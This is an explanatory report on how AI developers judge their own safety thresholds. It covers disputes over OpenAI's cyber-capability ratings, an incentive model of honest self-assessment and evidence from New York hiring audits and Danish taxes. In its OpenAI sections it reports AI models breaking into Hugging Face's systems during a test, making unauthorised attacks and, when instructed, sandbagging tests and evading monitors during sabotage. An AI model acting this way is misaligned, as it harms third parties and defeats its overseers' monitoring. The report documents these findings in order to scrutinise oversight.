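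Anthropic can reach its current threshold for automated research if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The company's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

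The estimate is 1.5% below the threshold of two, and most of the people who studied the evidence doubt that the company crossed it. If the framework required proof of a crossing, it would therefore not apply. But nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 1.5%, so the framework would apply if it covered every case in which the company could not rule out a crossing.

The definition Anthropic uses combines the two standards. The company must "observe or expect" a doubled pace, but need only find it "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. The test applies "if we determine" that it does, so it is a self-judging rule, much like the French reservation in *Norwegian Loans*.

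On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Because the threshold counts expectations, a company can act before the acceleration appears in its results. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check its determination that it met the threshold.

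Google's framework uses different standards for different dangers. Its level for stealthy behaviour applies when Google "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control. One of its levels for AI research applies only if a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has already sped up substantially, so the level applies only after the event it is supposed to help Google prepare for. OpenAI changed standards as its evidence grew. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical capability. By September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model did.

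The standard of proof also affects how thoroughly a developer tests its models. If safeguards require proof of danger, weak testing helps the developer because it is less likely to produce that proof. A developer that must apply safeguards until it rules the danger out has a reason to test thoroughly, since good evidence of safety is its only way to avoid them. The disadvantage of this second approach is false alarms. As models improve, they pass more of the cheap capability tests, and the developer then has to pay for slow studies to show that a harmless model is harmless. The "cannot rule it out" standard therefore works best when the safeguard is fairly cheap.

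### How the law adopts companies' own thresholds

According to GovAI, companies' frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators and officials preserved much of the discretion that the frameworks gave companies.

SB 53 enforces the thresholds that large developers write, so a framework's wording has legal effects. If a framework applies a safeguard only "if we determine" that a model has some ability, the Attorney General could penalise a developer that never made the determination, ignored the result or lied about it. But a developer that made the determination honestly and got it wrong would have followed its framework. The developer therefore still judges when the safeguard applies. A framework that named an exact test and a passing score would be much easier to enforce, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to avoid writing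 one.

Developers can also separate their legal obligations from their voluntary promises. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. The state would presumably enforce those documents, so there may be no legal penalty for disregarding a threshold that appears only in the voluntary policy.

SB 53's rule on material changes restricts revisions slightly, since a developer must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. If the law had been in force in May 2025, Anthropic might have had to give public reasons for its footnote, but it would not have needed anyone's permission. The company would also have been the first to decide whether a change it called minor was material.

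Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice also set their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria, but the Code specifies four risks they must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore sets tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. The Code required it to assess harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, but let it decide how much of that risk to accept.

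### Whether the judge has to be the developer

Developers argue that no formula can replace expert judgement. Tests measure skills related to a danger rather than the danger itself, so somebody has to decide what a score means in practice. Google accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a legislature fixed a test and a score today, models might soon reach that score without being dangerous, or developers might train their models to stay just below it.

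Sometimes the developer also has the best evidence. Google argues that outsiders may put more effort than it does into drawing out a model's ability to help with weapons, but that nobody is likely to put much more effort than it does into AI research, so it uses its own records of how fast its research is moving. But OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so on that subject the same reasoning would favour a government laboratory, which would be better informed than the company.

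Critics reply that the same company writes the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the scores and can revise the rule. Each choice may be reasonable on its own, but a company under pressure to release a model can settle every close decision in favour of releasing it, and outsiders see mostly the final rating. Safeguard requirements leave similar room for judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's protections against misuse would have to provide.

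Thresholds need expert judgement, as the developers say, but the experts don't have to work for the developer. METR's staff reached the figure of 1.97 from outside Anthropic, once they had the unredacted report. Anthropic accepts much of the critics' point. It says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough.

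## OpenAI's decisions on its cybersecurity thresholds in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply the cybersecurity thresholds in its Preparedness Framework to several new models, and outsiders disputed its decisions in February and again in July. The disputes are a test of how well a developer judges how far its own rules apply when a strict reading would delay its work and cost it money.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

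In early February, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one of three sets of tests. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three and solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it could have argued for a lower one. Instead it accepted the High rating and added monitoring, identity checks for some users and other protections against misuse.

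A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to contain a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. It argued that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text seemed clear and that OpenAI had not followed it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

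Four parts of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 bear on the dispute.

| Part of the framework | Wording | Whose reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for "large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project's |
| Description of the risk, in the same row | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its management of all other risks | OpenAI's |
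| Separate entry on long-range autonomy | Requires a misalignment report if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked area | Unclear |
| Possible safeguards against a misaligned model | Include the claim that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously | The Midas Project's |

On balance, the text supports the Midas Project's reading. The list of required safeguards includes other conditions, such as large-scale internal deployment, but none about autonomy. OpenAI took its phrase from the neighbouring column, which explains the danger. If only autonomous models needed a misalignment report, as the separate entry on autonomy could imply and OpenAI would presumably argue, that entry would already cover them in every area, and the special line for cybersecurity would be largely redundant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had identified cybersecurity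 as the only area that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that if the danger arises only when a model can act alone for long periods, a model that can't do so doesn't need the protection. But the framework already lets OpenAI make this argument by citing a model's lack of autonomy as one of its safeguards, with the evidence set out in a report to its Safety Advisory Group. On OpenAI's reading, it doesn't have to produce that report.

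Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, it still had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. It had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have evidence of the ability, and it treated the ability as absent. In the same document, it used a different standard of proof to classify the model as High, which it did because it could not rule High out. If OpenAI had applied that standard to autonomy, the safeguards would have been due under either reading of the framework.

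The evidence on autonomy was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a harder test by the security firm Irregular, which required it to plan and carry out attacks in several stages. But OpenAI wrote that its own network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of work. OpenAI also said it could not rule out the model being able to automate cyber operations from start to finish. That is hard to reconcile with confidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since OpenAI's own example of such autonomy is a cyberattack carried out without human direction.

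Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behaviour in GPT-5.3-Codex but a greater ability to sabotage AI research when told to. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI used in its defence.

OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a report on safeguards for internal deployment. If the Midas Project's reading is right, that admission is strong evidence for its case. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers only statements, so it would probably not help OpenAI.

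The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher gives the Midas Project's side of the dispute in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and points out that no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a model ships. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement about autonomy, and the model stayed on sale.

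### A second framework for legal duties

On 28 May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and stated in it that the document "is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of SB 53. OpenAI itself therefore chose which of its promises California can enforce. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had already separated its voluntary policy from its legal compliance documents in much the same way.

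The two OpenAI documents describe dangerous cyber capabilities in almost the same words, and the High and Critical thresholds reappear in the newer one as Tier 2 and Tier 3. The Preparedness Framework requires misalignment safeguards at High and a halt to development at Critical, but the newer document attaches neither requirement to its tiers. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which OpenAI sets, and may continue developing and using a model whose risk is within them. The document covers released models, but it covers models in internal use only "in some cases". The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would be much harder to make under this text.

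The legal framework is broader in other respects. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the legal framework uses SB 53's much lower threshold for catastrophe. The legal framework also requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could invalidate that justification. One practical argument for keeping the documents separate is that a company that could be fined for every lapse in following its most ambitious policy would have a reason to weaken it.

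The Attorney General might still be able to enforce the Preparedness Framework indirectly. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and falsely claiming to have followed the voluntary one could breach SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But since May, departing from the Preparedness Framework alone has probably not been a violation. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the enforceable document. Material changes go to a board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight".

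### The July incident and the Critical threshold

In July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and later asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on 25 July that several experts, including Calvin and Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston, thought the incident showed that the models had reached the Critical threshold. When Fortune asked OpenAI whether the models met that standard, the company said only that it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report.

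The first of two ways a model can meet the Critical threshold is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Johnston thought that a plain reading of the threshold covered the incident, but he acknowledged that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The phrase might require the most severe flaws, such as those that give an attacker deep control over an operating system, and it was unclear whether the July flaws qualified. On that reading, a single incident could rarely prove that a model was Critical, because it would reveal only a few flaws in a few systems.

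The second way to qualify has no severity requirement. A model qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack strategy against a hardened target when given "only a high level desired goal". OpenAI therefore cannot defend a lower rating on severity alone. It would also need to explain why the attack was not novel, why the target was not hardened or why the models had more guidance than a general goal. OpenAI did not address those points in its announcements of 7 August and 1 September.

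OpenAI published a rating for only one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, it wrote that it had assessed the model as High rather than Critical, but it did not say whether it had reconsidered the rating after the break-in. There is only indirect evidence about the unreleased model's rating. On 1 September, OpenAI described a different model, Astra, as the first it had designated Critical, so it had not given that rating to either of the July models. OpenAI's framework treats test results as a lower bound, so a real break-in was a good reason to publish a new assessment.

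The incident also revived the February dispute. The models reportedly worked for days without human direction, so OpenAI could no longer easily argue that they lacked long-range autonomy, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were. But those safeguards might not have covered the July test, because the framework requires them for large-scale internal deployment, and a company could reasonably say that a hacking test is not deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's earlier monitoring had focused on internal deployments and major training runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

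OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Astra, from warning to release

In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, and it stressed that Astra had played no part in the July incident. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Over the following weeks, it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

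It is debatable whether these pauses satisfied the Preparedness Framework, which tells OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped part of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It could argue that the duty to halt began only on 1 September, when it was sure of the rating, and that it had specified the safeguards by then. But in February it had treated a model as High when it could not rule out that rating. The same approach would have required OpenAI to halt Astra's development from 7 August, at least until it had specified adequate safeguards.

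OpenAI also decides which safeguards are adequate, so it controls both when a halt begins and when it ends. In 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it designated Astra under the old text, which still did not specify the Critical safeguards. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) had stated their conclusion in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. The halt clause guarantees little if OpenAI can end a halt by approving its own safeguards, even though the clause looks like an exception to that conclusion.

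OpenAI had substantial evidence for the rating. Experts working with Astra saw it find previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, two days after designating it Critical, and initially limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient partly because Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors could also stop the model if it appeared to act without authorisation.

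Outside tests broadly support the rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided stronger support on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the successor. The network was hardened, and the testers had not planted a way in. The institute concluded that the result supports the Critical rating for both models. However, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models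 extra access at the start. The models also ran with their safeguards off, so the result supports OpenAI's view of what Astra can do but not its view that the safeguards are sufficient. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network, which is some evidence for OpenAI's decision to rate it lower.

There is more disagreement about how Astra behaves. OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But in September the UK institute, AISI, found that in its own simulations Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the components that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right because the tests measured different things, but they show that a developer's choice of test can affect whether its safeguards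 look sufficient.

On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When instructed to, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI had not seen Astra do this unprompted on any scale that changed its view of the model's alignment, but the finding weakens one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on to justify the release.

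### What outside pressure changed

The Iowa Department of Justice (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. They told it to preserve documents, protect whistleblowers and stop internal tests of advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. They relied on general laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. These laws do not depend on a capability threshold, so OpenAI could not avoid them by rating a model lower.

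California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). That claim does not depend on which document OpenAI chose as its framework under SB 53.

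Bonta blames the Hugging Face break-in on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). OpenAI's later tests partly support him. The company believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident, but it had reduced them for the test.

The Midas Project's complaint put OpenAI's reasoning on record but did not change its reading of the framework. In its February system card, OpenAI promised clearer wording for the framework, and in August it told Axios that it was rewriting the whole document. It appears to have published neither by early December. In response to SB 53, OpenAI wrote an enforceable framework with fewer specific commitments than its voluntary policy.

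The break-in had the largest effect on OpenAI's conduct. The company immediately suspended some research and later extended monitoring to training and tests that the old system had missed. Evidence about Astra's abilities also contributed to the change. The attorneys general did not get everything they asked for, since OpenAI kept testing Astra's hacking abilities in August. Those tests helped establish that the model was Critical, and a complete stop would have left the company knowing less about a more dangerous system.

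No regulator required the Astra rating, and OpenAI accepted delays, higher computing costs and restrictions on a major product because of it. This is good evidence that a developer can decide against its commercial interest, but weaker evidence that it can be the sole judge of the safeguards that follow. OpenAI has since asked for outside help with judging those safeguards. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which it published in October, calls on governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments.

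## What makes honest self-assessment pay, and what firms do when it does not

OpenAI accepted a burdensome rating for Astra in September 2026, but in February it had interpreted the same framework in the way that spared GPT-5.3-Codex further safeguards. How honestly a party judges its own position depends partly on what it stands to lose by answering honestly, and an economic model of tax evasion gives a rough way to calculate this.

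### A model of the choice

Suppose that a party cares only about money and knows that a rule applies to it. It will deny this when

**C > p × (F + R)**

- **C** is the cost of accepting that the rule applies, including paperwork, safeguards and income lost to delay.
- **p** is the chance that somebody discovers the false denial and can prove it.
- **F** is the fine.
- **R** is the business the party loses when its reputation suffers.

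A firm pays the fine (F) and loses business (R) only if its false self-assessment is discovered, so the model multiplies both by the probability of discovery (p). If accepting the rule costs $2 million and p is 10%, honesty saves the firm money only when F and R total more than $20 million.

OpenAI is so well known that nobody doubts SB 53 covers it. Its choice arises within its safety framework, where it has to decide whether a new model crosses a threshold that requires more safeguards. C is then mostly the income it loses while the release waits.

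The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $770 million a week. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, or for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act, is $1 million, which OpenAI takes in about every 13 minutes. Delaying a model release by a week would cost it much less than $770 million, because customers would keep paying for its existing models. Outsiders do not know what share of the week's revenue it would lose, so the table shows results for four possible shares. The calculations assume a one-week delay, a single violation, the maximum fine and no damage to reputation. For the EU, they also assume an annual turnover of $40 billion (four such quarters), which makes the 3% maximum fine $1.2 billion.

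| Share of a week's revenue lost | C | Chance of detection at which a $1 million fine makes honesty pay | Same, for $3 million (New York, later violations) | Same, for $1.2 billion (EU maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.77 million | 77% | 26% | 0.06% |
| 1% | $7.7 million | Fine too small | Fine too small | 0.6% |
| 10% | $77 million | Fine too small | Fine too small | 6% |
| 100% | $770 million | Fine too small | Fine too small | 64% |

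If the delay costs a firm more than 0.13% of a week's revenue, honest self-assessment costs it more than a single $1 million fine, even if the Attorney General is certain to find out. The state might count several violations, but it would need eight, each fined at the maximum, to match a delay that costs 1% of a week's revenue.

A fixed fine also matters less as a company grows. A $1 million fine is about 80 times as large a share of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold as it is for OpenAI. A fine of 3% of annual revenue takes the same share, eleven days' worth, from a company of any size.

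The EU column probably overstates the threat. The AI Act bases the maximum fine on turnover from the previous financial year, and OpenAI's quarterly revenue had almost tripled in a year, so the real maximum might be nearer $400 million. The Commission can also impose a smaller fine. But even a 2% chance of a $400 million fine has an expected cost of $8 million, which is more than the $7.7 million cost of the delay.

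Reputation could do more than the state fines to keep companies honest. With a 10% chance of detection, F and R together would have to exceed $77 million to make a $7.7 million delay worth accepting. About $76 million of that would have to come from lost business, which is about 0.2% of $40 billion. A company that expected to lose one in 500 of its paying customers would therefore have reason to be honest with or without the fine, assuming customers would hear about the false rating and care.

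### Conscience, liability and honest mistakes

The model treats a company as a single rational decision-maker. In practice, engineers and lawyers who know that a rating is false may, out of conscience, refuse to sign it or tell a regulator, which makes a false rating harder to produce and easier to discover.

A false rating can also lead to an accident that the company has to pay for. Adding h × D to the right-hand side of the formula accounts for this, where h is how much the missing safeguard raises the chance of an accident and D is what the accident would cost the company. If D is $1 billion, the damage threshold the state laws use to define catastrophic risk, a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the chance of an accident outweighs a $7.7 million delay. But companies seldom pay for all the damage they cause, and a court may be unable to trace the harm to the missing safeguard.

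People who run AI companies may also fear causing a disaster whether or not they would have to pay for it. That fear and the publicity after the Hugging Face break-in probably explain the Astra rating better than any state fine does.

The model's largest omission is honest error, since it assumes the party knows the right answer. A party makes an honest error when it tries to get the answer right and fails, and a strategic error when it gives the wrong answer because that is cheaper. Higher fines discourage strategic errors but do little about honest ones, because the party doesn't know it is mistaken. Clearer definitions help honest parties and leave dishonest ones with fewer excuses.

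It can be hard to tell an honest misreading of a rule from a self-serving one. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* describes how state agencies applied a 2024 policy on AI. Officials responsible for services to older people were unsure whether the policy covered an AI companion device, and their confusion looks honest. The Department of Motor Vehicles exempted its facial recognition system from review, although the state's guidelines clearly defined such systems as AI. The department may have read the guidelines carelessly, or it may have chosen a reading that let it avoid review.

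### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is a test of self-assessment. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, employers may not use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

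Each employer decides whether its software counts as such a tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the department's rules, this happens when an employer relies only on the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

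Suppose two employers use the same program to score applicants, and each gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions. The first gives interviews 35% and references 25%, so the score is the heaviest criterion and the law applies. The second gives interviews 45% and references 15%, so interviews outweigh the score and the law does not apply. An applicant sees the same screen in both cases. Either employer could also misdescribe its process, and few outsiders could contradict it.

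*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how much the public could learn under this law. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list based mainly on companies that had hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask whether the searches had missed anything.

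They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. The numbers were also low among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, where the team found 14 audits and 12 notices, so including employers with no jobs there does not fully explain the low totals. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the rates may differ elsewhere in the labour market.

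Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City in order to comply.

### Why a missing notice proves so little

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no evidence of compliance and cannot tell whether the law applies. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and only some involve a violation, so the study does not show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law.

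| Possible explanation | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use a tool of this kind | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is in scope |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes, if the tool is in scope |
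| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

Calculating a violation rate requires knowing how many employers use tools that the law covers, and only the employers have that information. The low numbers are therefore consistent with the incentive model, but they are equally consistent with few of the city's employers using such tools.

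The results that employers did publish are better evidence of strategic behaviour. The audits report an impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass a screening, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study by Groves and colleagues, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results.

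One employer posted an audit but removed it before the study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, in which case it no longer had to publish anything, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

Under the model, an employer might withhold a bad result because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, so C includes the cost of a possible lawsuit as well as the auditor's fee. Wright and colleagues argue that such lawsuits can cost much more than the fine, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year if each day counts as one violation. But the settlement they cite, over software that automatically rejected older applicants, was for $365,000, less than a year of maximum fines. Their argument therefore depends more on the city being unlikely to impose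 the maximum fine than on the size of that settlement.

Employers could also lawfully lower C by no longer using the software in the city, or by changing the hiring process so that the score no longer counted most. Legislators may welcome either change if it reduces reliance on automated decisions. An employer can also avoid learning of a problem by not commissioning an audit, which Wright and colleagues call deliberate ignorance. SB 53's summaries of internal risk assessments give AI developers a similar incentive not to look for problems.

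Some employers complied as a precaution. One published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool. Voluntary compliance makes it even harder to estimate how many other companies are evading the rule.

### The city's chance of finding out

For most of the time the law has been in force, an employer that wrongly declared that the law did not apply to it had little reason to expect to be caught. The department relied on complaints, and an applicant who receives no notice usually does not know that software scored the application.

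In December 2025, the State Comptroller's office published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The office called enforcement "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. When the auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

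The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. All 32 companies had published audits, so they had already accepted that the law might apply to them. Even a perfect review of this group would have missed every employer that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to it.

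The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but this is weak reassurance because it rarely looked for them. In June, Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The testimony described an "education-first approach", which makes sense for honest errors but does little about strategic ones.

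In their academic study, Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. But the Comptroller's staff concluded in their audit that the department could act without waiting for complaints and seldom did.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, the change most likely to reach an employer that had said nothing.

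The department has since become more aggressive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, and if employers believe that, p has already risen.

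The City Council has not made scope easier to check. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and leaves Local Law 144 unchanged. The city has the same difficulty with its own software because it still relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

### Danish taxpayers and the second report

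Tax authorities can measure false self-assessment better, because they can audit people at random and find out what they earned. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed such an experiment in Denmark. The sample contained 42,784 taxpayers, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*. Auditors thoroughly examined a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest.

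Tax authorities normally audit returns that look suspicious, which reveals little about everyone else. The experiment audited a randomly selected half of its sample, so the audited half represented the whole sample, and researchers could compare how the two halves behaved afterwards.

Evasion was close to zero on income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the tax authority, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was low. Kleven and colleagues concluded that this was more because third-party reporting makes cheating difficult than because taxpayers are reluctant to cheat.

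The following year, the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters warning that an audit was likely. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported. In terms of the model, the letters increased p where it had been low. Where an employer had already reported the income, p was close to 100%, so a letter could add little.

These results suggest that a second source of information can encourage honesty more than a larger fine can. But that source must have no reason to please the party it reports on, as an experiment with pollution auditors in India showed.

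### From income to AI capability

The Danish findings apply best to triggers that are facts about a company, such as its revenue. Training compute can sometimes be checked in the same way. When a developer rents chips, the cloud company's bills are a second record of how much computing it bought, although they may not show how much went into one model. A developer that owns its data centres is more like a self-employed taxpayer, because it holds most of the records itself.

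An auditor with enough bank records can usually establish a person's income, but two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree about what it can do. METR, for instance, saw Anthropic's unredacted report and still could not be sure whether the company had crossed its threshold for automated research. Measuring how often firms underrate their models' capabilities to evade a rule would require correct ratings for comparison, and near a threshold there may be no correct rating.

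The Danish tax authority cannot thoroughly audit every taxpayer every year, but so few companies train the largest AI models that a regulator could examine all of them. However, p is the chance of proving that an answer was false, so it may remain low even with monthly inspections if experts disagree about a model.

Large fines for wrong ratings could also distort how honest developers behave. One developer might rate every model as dangerous and pay for safeguards it did not need. Another might test less, because less testing leaves less evidence that it should have known its rating was wrong. Fines for skipping a promised test or hiding its result carry less of this risk, because an examiner can check whether a test took place, much as a tax auditor can check whether an employer paid a wage.

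## Disclosure: registers, stated reasons and whistleblowers

Employers kept Danish taxpayers honest by sending the tax authority the same figures the taxpayers had to report. AI regulators seldom have such a second source, so legislators mostly require companies to disclose information about themselves.

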